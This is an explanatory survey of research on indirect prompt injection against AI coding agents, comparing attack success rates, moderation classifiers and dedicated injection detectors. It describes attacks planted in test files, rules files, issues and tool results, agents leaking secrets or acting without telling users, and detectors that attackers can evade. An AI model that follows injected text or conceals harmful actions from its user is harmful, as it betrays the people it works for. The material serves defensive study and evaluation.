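How often an attack succeeds also depends on what the user asks the agent to do, even when the attack itself stays the same. In *Beyond the Payload*, Zhu, Zhao and colleagues (2026) planted malicious code in copies of 20 real projects and had Codex with GPT-5.4 work on them in a total of 1,920 runs. They counted an attack as successful if a secret they had placed on the machine reached their dummy server.

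| What the user asked for | Attack success rate |
|---|---|
| Run the tests | 45.5% |
| Install and build the project | 24.9% |
| Add a requested feature | 14.8% |
| Fix a reported bug | 8.6% |

The rate for running tests was more than five times the rate for fixing a bug. In a closer comparison, agents alerted the user in 8.2% of test runs and 30.9% of installations. The gap persisted even among runs in which they had read the malicious file. Zhu and colleagues suggest that an agent treats an installation file as something to check and a test file as something to execute. Running tests was also the riskiest request in smaller trials with GPT-5.5 in Codex, GPT-5.4 in the OpenCode harness, and Claude Sonnet 4.6 in Claude Code, but Claude Code was the most resistant overall.

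Other choices by the user made less difference. Attacks succeeded slightly less often when the user's request was very short and vague, apparently because the agent did less work and was less likely to reach the malicious code. Giving the agent security rules made it warn the user more often but did not clearly reduce successful attacks, because the warning often came after the code had run.

This study measures a problem related to prompt injection, rather than prompt injection itself. The attacker planted code instead of written instructions, and a user who asks the agent to run the tests is asking it to execute whatever the test files contain. Still, the results show that a single success rate for "Codex with GPT-5.4" would leave out most of what determines the risk.

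### When attackers can keep trying

Unlike scripted attacks, human attackers adjust when they fail. *How Vulnerable Are AI Agents to Indirect Prompt Injections?* (Dziemian, Lin and colleagues, 2026) reports on a public competition run by the AI security company Gray Swan with government institutes and several AI companies. Over three weeks, 464 participants made 271,588 attempts on 13 models. In most scenarios an attempt counted as a success only if the agent took the harmful action and its final reply gave the user no sign of it.

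Attacks succeeded at least some of the time against all 13 models, from 0.5% of attempts for Claude Opus 4.5 to 8.5% for Gemini 2.5 Pro. Across all models, 2.51% of attempts succeeded in the coding scenarios, compared with 4.82% against agents that use other tools and 3.13% against agents that operate a computer's graphical interface. The researchers suggest that their coding scenarios, which they based on real agent sessions, may have resembled the models' safety training more closely.

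Dziemian and colleagues describe their results as an upper bound for single-turn attacks, because participants could see the whole preceding conversation and knew which action to aim for, while a real attacker would have to guess. But the scoring lowers the measured rate. The denominator includes every exploratory attempt, even those never submitted for judging, and an attack that did harm but left a visible trace usually counted as a failure.

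Only one attempt in 200 succeeded against Claude Opus 4.5, but participants eventually succeeded in 13 of the 37 scenarios that counted. Successes against all the models kept accumulating at a roughly steady rate.

VentureBeat reports another example, from Anthropic's tests of Claude Opus 4.6. In a restricted coding environment, all 200 attempts failed. In a graphical environment without extra safeguards, a single attempt succeeded 17.8% of the time, and the chance of at least one success within 200 attempts was 78.6%. Repeated attempts therefore helped the attacker a great deal, but much less than they would have if the attempts had been independent, in which case the chance would have reached about 86% after ten.

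The models in the competition are now about a year old, and at least some of their successors do better. Anthropic says its later model Mythos 5 had the lowest attack success rate yet recorded on a prompt-injection benchmark from Gray Swan.

### Why the rates cannot be compared directly

*Your AI, My Shell* (Liu, Zhao and colleagues, 2025) reports the highest well-known success rate, which is also one of the oldest. It tested two AI code editors, Cursor and GitHub Copilot, and found that attacks succeeded up to 84% of the time. Researchers still cite this number, but it describes products from mid-2025 in a very exposed configuration. The testers had turned off user approval of each command. They put the malicious text in a file of coding rules, which the editor was supposed to follow, and in the main test the user asked the editor to apply those rules. Partly completed attacks also counted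 as successes, although a manual check found that about 90% of the successes were complete. In the same study, the rate fell to 41.1% for Copilot with Gemini 2.5 Pro.

Success rates can vary nearly as much for reasons unrelated to the agent. In *Workspace Topology as an Attack Vector in Agentic Coding Assistants*, Day, Yadlapalli and colleagues (2026) kept the model, harness and injected text the same and varied only the repository. The attack succeeded in 44.0% of sessions in the projects with the simplest structure and 26.5% in those most thoroughly divided into separate parts. A researcher who tested only the simplest projects would therefore report a rate about two thirds higher than one who tested only the most divided.

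| Study | Models | Harness | Kind of attack | What the rate is a share of | Rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Liu and colleagues | Claude 4 Sonnet, Gemini 2.5 Pro, Cursor's automatic choice | Cursor and GitHub Copilot, commands approved automatically | Instructions in a coding-rules file | 314 attacks per set-up, one run each | 41.1% to 84.1% |
| Dziemian and colleagues | 13 models from 2025 | Staged coding sessions | Text by human competitors | All attempts in coding scenarios | 2.51% |
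| Isbarov and colleagues | Several from four providers' workflows | Live GitHub workflows | Eleven chosen scenarios | Combinations of attack and agent | 15 of 23 |
| Zhu and colleagues | GPT-5.4 | Codex | Malicious code in the project | About 480 runs per type of request | 8.6% to 45.5% |
| Day and colleagues | gpt-oss-120b | OpenCode | One fixed instruction | Sessions per type of repository | 26.5% to 44.0% |
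| Nguyen and colleagues, main test | 19 models | Mini-SWE-Agent | 56 scripted scenarios | Runs, averaged across models | 19.6% |
| Nguyen and colleagues, replay | Five of the 19 | Claude Code and Codex CLI | Attacks that had already succeeded | 456 replayed cases | 22.4% |
| Nakibly and Babo | Five models from 2026 | Dummy tools, one response | Real attacks from GitHub | 43 attacks per model | 0% for four models, 19% for one |

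Success rates can differ several-fold depending on which attempts are counted. In the competition, 8.5% of all attempts on Gemini 2.5 Pro succeeded. When Dziemian and colleagues later tested the same model on a selection of attacks that had each worked on at least one model, 45% succeeded. The second figure leaves out the thousands of failed attempts it took to find those attacks.

The studies also define success differently. Liu and colleagues counted partly completed attacks, Dziemian and colleagues usually required the agent to hide what it had done, and Zhu and colleagues required a secret to reach a server. The same run could therefore succeed under one definition and fail under another. This makes a difference between two models in one study better evidence than a difference between two studies, provided that both models had the same tasks and budget. The budget matters because it can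 cut runs short, as it did for Claude Sonnet 4.6.

Multiplying one of these success rates by the census rate of one attack in 3.3 million items would give a misleadingly small estimate of the chance that any given issue compromises an agent. Attackers choose projects that run agents, and the census omits visible attacks. One successful issue can also be enough to expose a project's credentials.

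## Why does a toxic-content classifier miss an injected instruction?

Many companies already run a content moderation classifier over their models' inputs and outputs. *Llama Guard 4 12B*, Meta's documentation for version 4 of its Llama Guard classifier, refers developers who want to detect prompt attacks to a separate model. Some descriptions of moderation classifiers nevertheless suggest that they catch injected instructions too. *OneShield* (DeLuca, Zhang and colleagues, 2025), a paper on IBM's guardrail system, lists "mitigating prompt injections" among Llama Guard's functions.

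The main obstacle is that a moderation classifier usually receives little beyond the text itself, which is often not enough to identify an injection.

### What a moderation classifier receives and returns

OpenAI offers its moderation model to developers for free. Developers can send it text, images or both, or request moderation scores along with another model's reply. The moderation model returns a score between 0 and 1 and a yes-or-no verdict for each of 13 categories. It also returns an overall flag, which is positive if it classifies the content as potentially harmful. OpenAI tells developers to use the scores as signals for their own policy rather than block content automatically.

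Llama Guard is a language model that developers can run on their own machines. Meta's *Model Cards & Prompt formats* explains that the model receives a list of forbidden categories and a conversation, and outputs either "safe" or "unsafe" followed by the codes of the categories that the conversation violates. Llama Guard can check the user's message before the main model replies, or check the reply with the user's message as context.

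Google's Jigsaw unit built the Perspective API to help websites moderate comments. It scores a comment for toxicity and a few related qualities. *AprielGuard* (2025), a paper from the software company ServiceNow, lists it and OpenAI's service as widely used moderation tools.

| Classifier | Categories |
|---|---|
| OpenAI's moderation model | Harassment; threatening harassment; hate; threatening hate; illicit acts; violent illicit acts; self-harm; intent to self-harm; instructions for self-harm; sexual content; sexual content involving minors; violence; graphic violence |
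| Llama Guard 4 | Violent crimes; non-violent crimes; sex-related crimes; child sexual exploitation; defamation; specialised advice; privacy; intellectual property; indiscriminate weapons; hate; suicide and self-harm; sexual content; elections; code interpreter abuse |
| Perspective API | Toxicity; severe toxicity; identity attack; insult; profanity; threat |

None of these categories covers attempts to redirect a model.

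These classifiers also make many mistakes within their own categories. On Meta's English test set, Llama Guard 4 caught 69% of the harmful replies and flagged 11% of the acceptable ones. OpenAI's *omni moderation information for developers* gives each category a score that combines the share of harmful items the model finds with the share of its flags that are correct, where 1 is perfect. The scores range from 0.950 for sexual content to 0.637 for threatening harassment, with 0.747 for illicit acts. So when a moderation classifier misses an injection that contains harmful content, it may just be making an ordinary error.

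Much of what coding agents read comes from tools, and OpenAI's moderation scans only part of it. It covers the arguments and results of tool calls, so it would scan an issue that a stranger wrote and the agent fetched. It does not cover tool names, descriptions or schemas (the definitions of what input a tool accepts), so it would not scan a malicious instruction in a tool description.

Llama Guard's format has only two roles, user and agent, and a tool result belongs to neither. A developer who wants to check a stranger's comment has to present it as if the user or the agent had written it. Even if the harness has a record of where the comment came from, the classifier doesn't receive that information.

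### One sentence from three authors

Suppose that a coding agent's context contains the sentence "Run the setup script before the tests."

If the user typed it, it is an instruction and the agent should follow it.

If the instruction to run the setup script comes from the maintainer's guide for contributors, the right response depends on the user's task. An agent asked to run the tests should probably run the script first, since that is how the project works. But if the user asked for a French translation of the guide, the agent should translate the instruction without running anything.

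A stranger's pull request comment that says to run the setup script may be sincere advice. But if the pull request also replaces that script, following the comment would make the maintainers' agent run the stranger's code with the maintainers' permissions. The possible damage depends on whether the agent can run commands and which credentials it can reach. An agent that can only read and reply couldn't run the script.

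A moderation classifier that receives only this sentence will give it the same score in all three cases, presumably a very low one. A low score would be correct, because the sentence contains none of the hate, violence or sexual content that the classifier was trained to detect.

Let $x$ be the text, $s$ its source, $u$ the user's task and $a$ the set of actions available to the agent. A moderation classifier computes a score $f(x)$, but whether the text is an injection depends on $x$, $s$, $u$ and $a$. If the same text is an injection in one situation but not in another, $f(x)$ is the same in both, so any verdict based only on the score must be wrong in one of them. A larger model, more training data or a different threshold would not help, because the classifier's input doesn't contain the difference between the two situations.

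The cost depends on how often the text is hostile. If a fraction $p$ of all the appearances of $x$ are attacks, a classifier that sees only $x$ can flag all of them or none of them, so its lowest possible error rate on that text is

$$\min(p,\ 1-p)$$

If the setup sentence is an attack in one of every 1,000 appearances, a classifier that always allows it is right 99.9% of the time but misses every attack. Flagging it every time would raise 999 false alarms for each attack caught.

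This argument is strongest for text that is common in both roles, such as ordinary project instructions. Other text is rarely innocent. For an instruction to copy out an access token, like the one in the Gemini CLI repository issue, $p$ is close to 1 and the wording alone is nearly enough to identify an attack, though people also quote such instructions when they report attacks.

Knowing the source, task and permissions doesn't settle every case either. The stranger who mentions the setup script may be an attacker or a helpful contributor, and both could write the same comment about the same pull request. This information makes it possible to distinguish many cases that look identical from the text alone, but a person or system still has to judge them correctly.

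### Two jobs with different victims and remedies

The AI industry has worked on moderation for longer than on prompt injection, and has sometimes described injection as a version of the same problem. In December 2023, Meta launched Purple Llama, a collection of safety tools that included the first Llama Guard. Willison, in *Announcing Purple Llama*, complained that the material mentioned prompt injection only once and incorrectly described it as "attempts to circumvent content restrictions". That description fits a jailbreak better. It leaves out attacks in which a stranger tries to make somebody else's agent leak a password, which may not break any content restriction.

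In a 2025 interview for Help Net Security's *LlamaFirewall*, Meta security engineer Sahana Chennabasappa similarly said that the industry's focus had been "mostly limited to content moderation guardrails" for chatbots, and argued that this overlooked prompt injection. Chennabasappa was presenting Meta's new security tools for agents, so had a reason to stress the gap, but Willison had pointed it out before those tools existed.

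| | Content moderation | Defence against indirect injection |
|---|---|---|
| Who is harmed | People who read the content, or whom someone could hurt by using it | The user or project whose agent reads the text |
| Evidence | Mainly the words or the image | The words, their author, the user's task and the agent's permissions |
| Usual remedy | Refuse, remove the content, ask a person to review it, or act against the account | Let the agent use the text as information but stop it from carrying out the unwanted action |
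| What a failure produces | Abusive or dangerous content | An action that the user did not want, which may look ordinary |

Remedies for toxic content can be wrong for prompt injection. OpenAI suggests that developers use moderation results to intervene with accounts that submit flagged content, but in an indirect attack that account often belongs to the victim. Removing the content can also be a mistake, because an issue that contains an injected instruction may describe a real bug, which the agent could fix without following the instruction.

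Running the moderation classifier on the agent's output may also miss an injection, because the result can be an unremarkable code change. Nguyen and colleagues included scenarios with injected instructions to lower a version number in a project file or change an account's role from viewer to administrator. Developers also make these small edits for good reasons, and the edits contain no hate, violence or sexual content for the classifier to detect.

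When Llama Guard checks an agent's reply, it also receives the user's message, so it could in principle detect that nobody asked for the change. However, the standard prompt in Meta's documentation is for checking whether the last message contains unsafe content under the listed categories, not whether the reply matches the request.

### How moderation classifiers did in tests

*When Benchmarks Lie* (Fomin, 2026) compares several classifiers, including Llama Guard 3, on about 105,000 texts from 18 public datasets. Llama Guard 3 caught 97.4% of harmful requests but only 27.4% of indirect injections, and it flagged 3.0% of harmless texts. Fomin works for the AI security company Zenity.

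This looks like strong support for the argument above, but several features of the test complicate it.

The 97.4% comes from 920 prompts in two collections of harmful requests, many of which ask for something dangerous quite directly. In *AprielGuard*'s tests on a broader set of 11 public safety datasets, the same version of Llama Guard caught 68% of harmful content. The gap between detecting harmful content and detecting injections is therefore probably smaller than Fomin's two figures suggest.

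The injections also came from a narrow range of situations. One dataset contained emails, tables and code with instructions inserted at the end, and the other contained emails from a public injection contest. Fomin had to leave out a third dataset, the closest to a coding agent reading an issue, because its injections arrive in tool responses and Llama Guard's format can't represent tool messages. Llama Guard 3 also has no separate place for system instructions, so Fomin put them at the start of the user's message.

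Llama Guard caught only 28.9% of jailbreaks. Missing source information can't explain this, because jailbreaks come from the user. A simpler explanation is that Meta trained Llama Guard to recognise harmful subject matter, not attempts to manipulate a model. A classifier that Fomin trained on both kinds of text caught 60.4% of the indirect injections at the same false-positive rate, so their wording must have contained evidence that Llama Guard did not use.

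Fomin's results are good evidence that Llama Guard 3 is a poor injection filter, but weaker evidence for the argument from identical text. A direct test of that argument would place the same sentences in harmless and hostile situations and check whether a classifier could distinguish the two cases.

ServiceNow's tests allow a broader comparison because *AprielGuard* labels harm and attacks separately, so a text can have either label, both or neither. For example, a question about how to make a bomb is harmful but doesn't attack the model, while a prompt that tries to replace the designer's instructions with a request for a friendly greeting is an attack with harmless content. The table shows the share of harmful items and the share of attacks that three classifiers caught in public datasets of prompts and conversations, and in ServiceNow's own collection of agent workflows, which include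 tool calls and their results.

| Classifier | Harmful content, public datasets | Attacks, public datasets | Harmful content, agent workflows | Attacks, agent workflows |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama Guard 3 | 68% | 37% | 23% | 18% |
| Llama Guard 4 | 67% | 48% | 21% | 20% |
| gpt-oss-safeguard (20 billion parameters), with a written policy | 86% | 44% | 46% | 19% |

On the public datasets, all three were much better at finding harmful content than at finding attacks. Prompt Guard 2, the separate model that Meta recommends for prompt attacks, caught 77% of the attacks, with 17% false positives, but only 2% of the harmful content. Most of these attacks were prompts that a user might type, not text that an agent retrieved.

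Both versions of Llama Guard were also poor at finding harmful content in the agent workflows, so looking for harm instead of injection doesn't fully explain their trouble with agents. Some workflows run to 32,000 tokens and mix messages with reasoning and tool calls, unlike a short chat. ServiceNow designed this collection itself and trained its own classifier, which came first, on similar material. This choice of test may partly explain its competitors' low scores.

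### What happened when the filter stood in front of an agent

The tests above measured detection, but Nguyen and colleagues placed guard models between an agent and its environment and measured how often attacks still succeeded. They tested Llama Guard 3 and Alibaba's Qwen3Guard on a subset of 20 attacks and up to ten tasks where undefended agents were especially vulnerable.

| Defence | Attack success rate |
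|---|---|
| None | 58.2% |
| Llama Guard | 44.0% |
| Qwen Guard | 43.8% |

Each guard reduced successful attacks by about a quarter, but it may not have caught a quarter of the injections, because the agent would have ignored some of the injected text anyway.

These results also don't show how the guards perform as moderation classifiers, because Nguyen and colleagues replaced the guards' usual harm categories with a direct question. They gave each guard the text and asked whether the text was an attempt to override an AI assistant's instructions or introduce malicious behaviour. The guard had to answer "malicious" or "benign". If it answered "malicious", the agent received a fixed placeholder instead of the text.

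The filter's question to the guards addressed the right problem, which a list of harm categories would not have done. But it wasn't in the format that Meta designed for Llama Guard, and a small model trained to answer one kind of question may do badly on another. The filter also sent only the text, without the user's task or any information about the author, so a guard would have had to guess about a sentence like the one about the setup script. The experiment can't show how much of the weak result came from the unfamiliar format and how much from the missing information, and Nguyen and colleagues restrict their conclusion to the configuration they tested.

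The size of the reduction is also uncertain. The researchers ran five models, but not on every combination of attack and task under each condition. The undefended runs covered only seven of the ten tasks for one model and 70 of 200 combinations for another, so the averages with and without a guard come from partly different sets of attacks. Both averages also come from a deliberately difficult subset, where the undefended attack success rate was about three times the average in the full benchmark.

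### Where harm and injection overlap

Moderation can help against some injections, because some injected text is harmful by any standard. Of the 3,157 attacks in *AprielGuard*'s agent workflows, 2,411 (76%) also had a label for harmful content. ServiceNow wrote the scenarios, so this figure is weak evidence of how often real attacks contain harmful content. Such content seems less common in the real attacks that Nakibly and Babo collected. A classifier with a privacy or hacking category might reasonably flag the attempts to steal secrets, but these were fewer than half of the attacks. A request to approve a pull request doesn't obviously fit most of the categories in the table above.

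Some taxonomies include computer crime. Meta lists hacking under non-violent crimes, and Llama Guard's "code interpreter abuse" category covers attempts to overload a system, escape from an isolated environment or gain extra privileges. An injection that asks for one of these falls within the taxonomy, at least if the classifier also checks the commands the agent writes. But Meta's published accuracy figures average only the other 13 categories, although code interpreter abuse is the most relevant to coding agents. OpenAI's "illicit" category is a looser fit, since it covers advice or instruction on how to commit illicit acts. Someone who tells an agent to send a file to a certain address is giving an order rather than explaining how to do something, and whether the act is illicit depends on whose file it is.

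Developers can also change what a classifier looks for. According to Meta's documentation, developers can rewrite Llama Guard's category descriptions, so they could add one for attempts to redirect an agent. OpenAI's gpt-oss-safeguard comes with no default policy because each developer is supposed to write one. In the ServiceNow tests, its policy covered attacks as well as harmful content, but it caught only 19% of the attacks in agent workflows, with a false-positive rate of 1%. This result is discouraging, but it reflects one policy, written by a team that was promoting a different model, and a better policy might have caught more.

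The wording of the question can make a large difference. Fomin used four different prompts to ask Llama 3.1 8B, a general-purpose model, to judge about 10,000 texts.

| Prompt given to the model | Indirect injections caught | Harmless texts flagged |
|---|---|---|
| Says only to classify the text as safe or unsafe | 11.0% | 1.4% |
| Names indirect injection | 23.5% | 0.5% |
| Gives three examples | 46.0% | 3.5% |
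| Tells the model to act as a security analyst | 93.0% | 18.9% |

Naming the problem in the prompt took almost no effort, yet it doubled the detection rate and reduced false alarms. The last prompt's results are less impressive than they look, because it led the model to flag 91.1% of the harmless emails in one of the datasets that also contained injected emails. The model seems to have treated nearly every email in that dataset as an attack.

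The argument from identical text applies only when the guard's input is $x$ alone, so the most effective reply is to also tell the guard who wrote the text, how it reached the agent, what the user asked for and what the agent can do. If the input shows that a stranger wrote the setup sentence and that the user only wanted a summary of the comments, the guard has enough information to flag an attempt by the agent to run the script. A company could build this on top of an existing moderation model, but the model would be doing a new task with new inputs, and its accuracy on hate speech would not show how well it did that task.

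This approach still needs reliable information about where content came from. A guard told only that a false crash report came through Sentry might accept it for that reason. The guard is also a language model that reads hostile text, and Meta warns that prompt injection could bypass or alter Llama Guard's behaviour.

### Toxic text that is not an attack

The opposite mistake is to treat offensive text as an attempt to manipulate the model. Suppose a user of an open-source project files an issue that is full of insults but explains exactly how to reproduce a bug. A moderation classifier would be right to flag the language. But a maintainer who treated the flag as evidence of prompt injection would keep a useful bug report from the agent and might start a security investigation into someone who had only been rude.

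*JavelinGuard* (Datta and Rajasekar, 2025), a paper from an AI security company, reports that existing classifiers often mistake toxic content for jailbreak attempts. It also reports errors in training and test data for such classifiers. In one public dataset, a harmless request about translating a historical novel was labeled "jailbreak", apparently because it told the model to override earlier requests.

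Their measurements are less clear about toxic text. They tested classifiers on ToxicChat, a collection of about 10,000 messages that people sent to a chatbot, of which 204 count as jailbreaks. The original Prompt Guard wrongly flagged 97.8% of the other messages, and one version of its successor flagged 1.6%. But those other messages include ordinary questions as well as toxic ones, and the original Prompt Guard also flagged about 98% of the harmless texts in four other datasets. It seems to flag almost any text, so its result on ToxicChat doesn't show that toxicity caused the errors.

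Benchmarks can encourage the same confusion. Fomin's collection puts harmful requests, jailbreaks and injections into a single "malicious" class. One dedicated injection detector tested on it flagged none of the harmful requests, and the scoring counted each one as a miss. But an injection detector is supposed to find attempts to redirect a model, so letting a plain harmful request through is arguably correct. A developer who chose a detector by its overall score on such a benchmark could end up with one that flags questions about weapons as injections.

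## Do classifiers built to detect injection work better?

Some work much better. In an October 2026 comparison of fifteen detectors, the best one caught 82% of the injections in one set of agent tasks and all of them in another, with a false-positive rate of 1%. But most of the others did far worse, and several did well on one benchmark and badly on another. Neither set of tasks involved software, and there are reasons to expect software projects to be harder to screen.

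### Training a detector and placing it in the loop

Training starts with texts that people or programs have labelled as injections or harmless. In a typical case, described in *PIDS-Bench*, Shire and Kim (2026) trained DeBERTa, a small language model often used to classify text, on 27,093 labelled prompts, 53% of them injections. The model gives each prompt a score between 0 and 1, and training adjusts its internal weights until injections tend to score high and harmless prompts low. Shire and Kim then tried thresholds from 0 to 1 on 3,989 other prompts, chose the one that best balanced missed attacks against false alarms, and fixed it before the final test.

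When Shire and Kim trained the classifier five times, changing only the random seed, the best threshold ranged from 0.01 to 0.904. The five versions did about equally well on ordinary test prompts, so a threshold has little meaning outside the model it was chosen for.

In a coding agent, the harness sends each tool result to the detector before adding it to the context. If the detector's score is below the threshold, the text goes through unchanged. Otherwise the harness can drop the text, stop and ask the user, or let the text through with a warning. Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* describes a detector that uses warnings. It scans file contents, web pages, shell output and responses from outside tools. When something looks like an attempt to hijack the agent, the harness adds a note telling the agent to treat the content as suspect and go back to what the user asked for.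 A false alarm then disrupts the work much less than a missing file would, but the agent still receives the injected text and may follow it. Anthropic gives no detection rate for this detector.

### Text, activations and the user's task

Most detectors are text classifiers like the one above. They receive only the text, so, like a moderation classifier, they can't tell when a sentence that is harmless from one author is hostile from another. Their advantage over moderation classifiers is that they were trained on attempts to redirect a model. They are also small and fast enough to run on every tool result.

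A probe instead uses a language model's activations, the numbers the model computes internally while it processes a text. Fomin built one by running each text through Llama 3.1 8B and recording the activations at the last token of the user's message, in the model's final layer. These form a long list of numbers, $h$. The probe multiplies each number by a weight, adds the results, and converts the sum to a score between 0 and 1:

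$$\text{score} = \frac{1}{1 + e^{-(w \cdot h + b)}}$$

Training sets only the weights $w$ and the constant $b$, and leaves the language model unchanged. The hope is that a model represents instructions differently from information, whatever the wording.

In *Beyond Over-Refusal*, Chen, Yin and colleagues (2026) combined probes on several layers and missed at most 0.2% of attacks of eight kinds, after training on only 200 examples. But those examples included two of the eight kinds, and the tasks, such as spam detection and summarising, didn't include coding. The false-positive rate is unclear, since it is given as 0.29% in the paper's text and 2.9% in its results table. Building a probe also requires access to a model's internals, so customers of a closed model would have to run a smaller open model alongside it and probe that.

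The third approach uses a general-purpose language model as a judge. The judge receives the user's request and the tool result, and decides whether the tool result is meant to make the agent do something the user did not ask for. The user's request supplies some of the context that text classifiers lack.

In *SPANGUARD*, Wang, Ma and colleagues (2026) also told their judge which tool and field the text came from. Their system first splits a tool result into blocks at points where the text changes abruptly. The judge, a small model, then decides whether each block contains a directive to the assistant and whether the user's task authorises it. The system removes any block that the judge does not clearly approve.

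Wang and colleagues tested this on AgentDojo, the simulated benchmark whose results poorly predicted attacks on live GitHub workflows. With GPT-4.1 mini as the agent, the attack success rate fell from 30.8% to 0.3%, while the share of tasks completed when there was no attack fell only from 73.7% to 70.5%. This is a very good result, but the test used six fixed attack templates that were already public.

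### Fifteen detectors on three benchmarks

Developers usually choose a detector by its benchmark scores. In *Passing the Test You Trained On*, Liu (2026) tested whether those scores predict how well the detector screens an agent's tool results.

Liu used two agent benchmarks, neither of which tests coding. AgentDojo covers office work, travel, banking and Slack messaging, and τ-bench simulates customer service for a shop and an airline. Both include the correct sequence of tool calls for each task, so Liu could run the calls without a language model and record what the tools returned. This produced 339 outputs from 97 AgentDojo tasks and 1,533 from 675 τ-bench tasks, all certain to be harmless.

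Liu produced injected outputs by planting published attacks in the data behind the tools and running the same calls again. Liu counted any output that differed from its clean version as injected. A third benchmark, BIPIA, consists of emails, tables and code-repair questions with attacks inserted. It is closer to the material developers usually use to compare detectors.

The table shows the detection rate at a 1% false-positive rate for seven of the fifteen detectors and for two judges that Liu told about the user's request.

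| Detector | AgentDojo | τ-bench | BIPIA |
|---|---|---|---|
| Horizon-Labs | 82.2% | 100.0% | 37.7% |
| Wolf Defender | 73.8% | 90.8% | 3.5% |
| Prismor | 72.2% | 15.2% | 4.0% |
| Prompt Guard 2 (larger version) | 69.4% | 57.9% | 10.4% |
| Sheltron | 20.1% | 95.2% | 57.2% |
| PIGuard | 2.1% | 52.7% | 95.1% |
| ProtectAI v2 | 0.5% | 10.1% | 0.7% |
| Judge (Qwen2.5 7B) | 57.4% | 54.3% | 14.9% |
| Judge (Llama 3.1 8B) | 55.3% | 78.3% | 8.3% |

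PIGuard ranked first on BIPIA, where it caught 95.1% of the injections, but it caught only 2.1% on AgentDojo. Overall, the detectors' rankings on BIPIA and AgentDojo were essentially unrelated, with a correlation of 0.01 (1 means the same order and 0 means no relation). The correlation between the two agent benchmarks was only 0.28, which could easily be chance with fifteen detectors.

These rates make the detectors look slightly better than they would in practice, because Liu set each threshold using the same harmless outputs used to test it. A developer has to choose a threshold before seeing the real traffic.

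The judges did reasonably well on both agent benchmarks but fell short of the best dedicated detectors. They also need more compute, since each tool result requires running a model with seven or eight billion parameters. Liu used a single prompt that asked mainly about unwanted actions, so a better prompt might have raised their scores. Giving a detector the user's request doesn't always help. Sheltron can accept the request as an extra input, but including it cut the detection rate on AgentDojo from 20.1% to 9.0%, probably because Sheltron's makers had not trained it to use that information.

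Wang and colleagues' much lower failure rate doesn't necessarily mean their judge caught far more injections. They measured how often the agent carried out an attack, and an undefended agent already ignored more than two thirds of the attacks. Liu counted every injection a detector missed, whether or not an agent would have followed it.

### What the detectors had trained on

PIGuard's training data is public, and Liu searched it for material from the benchmarks. It contained 1,116 BIPIA inputs: complete emails, tables and code answers, some with attacks and some without. Liu scored PIGuard only on BIPIA attacks absent from this data, so it had not simply memorised them. But PIGuard had been trained on the same kinds of document, with attacks inserted in the same way.

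PIGuard's training data also overlapped with the attacks that Liu planted in τ-bench. Those attacks came from a collection called InjecAgent, and PIGuard had trained on 53 of the collection's 62 attacks as short, separate prompts. When these attacks appeared inside tool results, PIGuard caught 52.1% of the results containing an attack it had trained on and 55.8% of those containing one it had not. Training on an attack's wording did not help PIGuard detect the attack when the surrounding text was unfamiliar.

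By contrast, Liu found none of the benchmarks' attacks in the parts of Horizon-Labs's training data that contained injections in documents or tool responses. But those examples, like the ones in the two agent benchmarks, had instructions planted in structured output, and Horizon-Labs came first on both benchmarks.

Liu concludes that detectors work on inputs that look like their training inputs. These two detectors fit that conclusion well, but they were the only ones with enough public data to check, and the search could find only exact copies. Sheltron's makers also say they trained it on agent-style inputs, but it caught only 20.1% of the attacks in AgentDojo. Prismor, which was trained on ordinary prompts, caught 72.2%. Liu's explanation for Prismor's result is that AgentDojo's attacks are blunt orders to the model, much like those a user might type. The form of the training data clearly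 matters, but it doesn't predict every result.

Detection rates also depend on the attacker's goal. On BIPIA, every detector except PIGuard missed most injections that asked for a harmless task unrelated to the user's request. PIGuard caught 93% of these, the next best caught 39%, and none of the others caught more than 20%.

### The cost in blocked tasks

If the harness drops a flagged tool result or stops the run, one false alarm can make a harmless task fail. In one AgentDojo task, the user asks the agent to change a password and pay a bill. The password tool returns a short message confirming that the password has changed, and PIGuard gives this message the highest possible injection score.

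Liu counted a task as blocked if the detector flagged any of the task's harmless outputs. The next table uses each detector's default threshold, which is what a developer would get by installing it without adjustment.

| Detector | AgentDojo outputs flagged | AgentDojo tasks blocked | τ-bench outputs flagged | τ-bench tasks blocked |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Horizon-Labs | 0.0% | 0.0% | 0.7% | 1.6% |
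| Prompt Guard 2 (larger version) | 0.6% | 2.1% | 0.0% | 0.0% |
| Wolf Defender | 0.9% | 3.1% | 0.0% | 0.0% |
| Prismor | 6.5% | 17.5% | 46.2% | 67.7% |
| Sheltron | 10.6% | 28.9% | 4.4% | 6.7% |
| PIGuard | 29.5% | 59.8% | 11.0% | 20.9% |
| ProtectAI v2 | 30.1% | 69.1% | 66.9% | 80.3% |

Unlike detection rates, false-positive rates carried over fairly well from one agent benchmark to the other, with a rank correlation of 0.67. This is useful because developers can measure false positives on their own agent's harmless traffic without needing attacks. They can't rely on ordinary prose for this measurement, since ProtectAI v2 flagged 1.2% of business emails and 0.5% of web pages, but 30.1% of AgentDojo's tool results.

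Wang and colleagues found a similar tradeoff when they ran a live agent behind PIGuard. The attack success rate fell from 30.8% to 1.3%, but the share of harmless tasks the agent completed also fell, from 73.7% to 40.0%.

### Learning the dataset instead of the attack

Fomin's experiments suggest how a detector can look nearly perfect in its makers' own tests but perform worse elsewhere. Fomin scored the probe by AUC, the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve. AUC is the probability that the probe scores a randomly chosen attack higher than a randomly chosen harmless text, so 0.5 is equivalent to guessing and 1 is a perfect ranking.

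In the usual kind of test, Fomin mixed all the datasets together, trained the probe on four fifths of the texts and tested it on the rest. The AUC was 0.996. Fomin then trained the probe on all but one dataset and tested it on the one left out, repeating this for each dataset. The AUC fell to 0.912. Given one malicious and one harmless text, the probe ranked the harmless one as more suspicious in about one pair in 250 in the first test and about one in eleven in the second. With probes on three other language models, the AUC fell by between 8.0 and 16.5 points.

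Many of the datasets contained only attacks or only harmless texts, so a classifier could score well by recognising which dataset a text came from. Fomin trained a separate classifier to do this, and it was right 89% of the time. When the training data included emails from the Enron collection of business emails, the probe classified 99.2% of the Enron test emails correctly. Without them, it classified only 82.6% correctly, flagging about one in six ordinary emails as malicious.

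Fomin doesn't claim that such shortcuts explain the whole gap, since removing the identified ones barely changed the score. Seven standard remedies for this kind of problem also failed to close the gap.

Shire and Kim's best detector scored 0.988 on F1, which combines the share of attacks found with the share of alarms that are real. It flagged only 1.2% of ordinary harmless prompts, but 31% of a set of 872 harmless prompts, taken from public collections, about security, system prompts or similar subjects.

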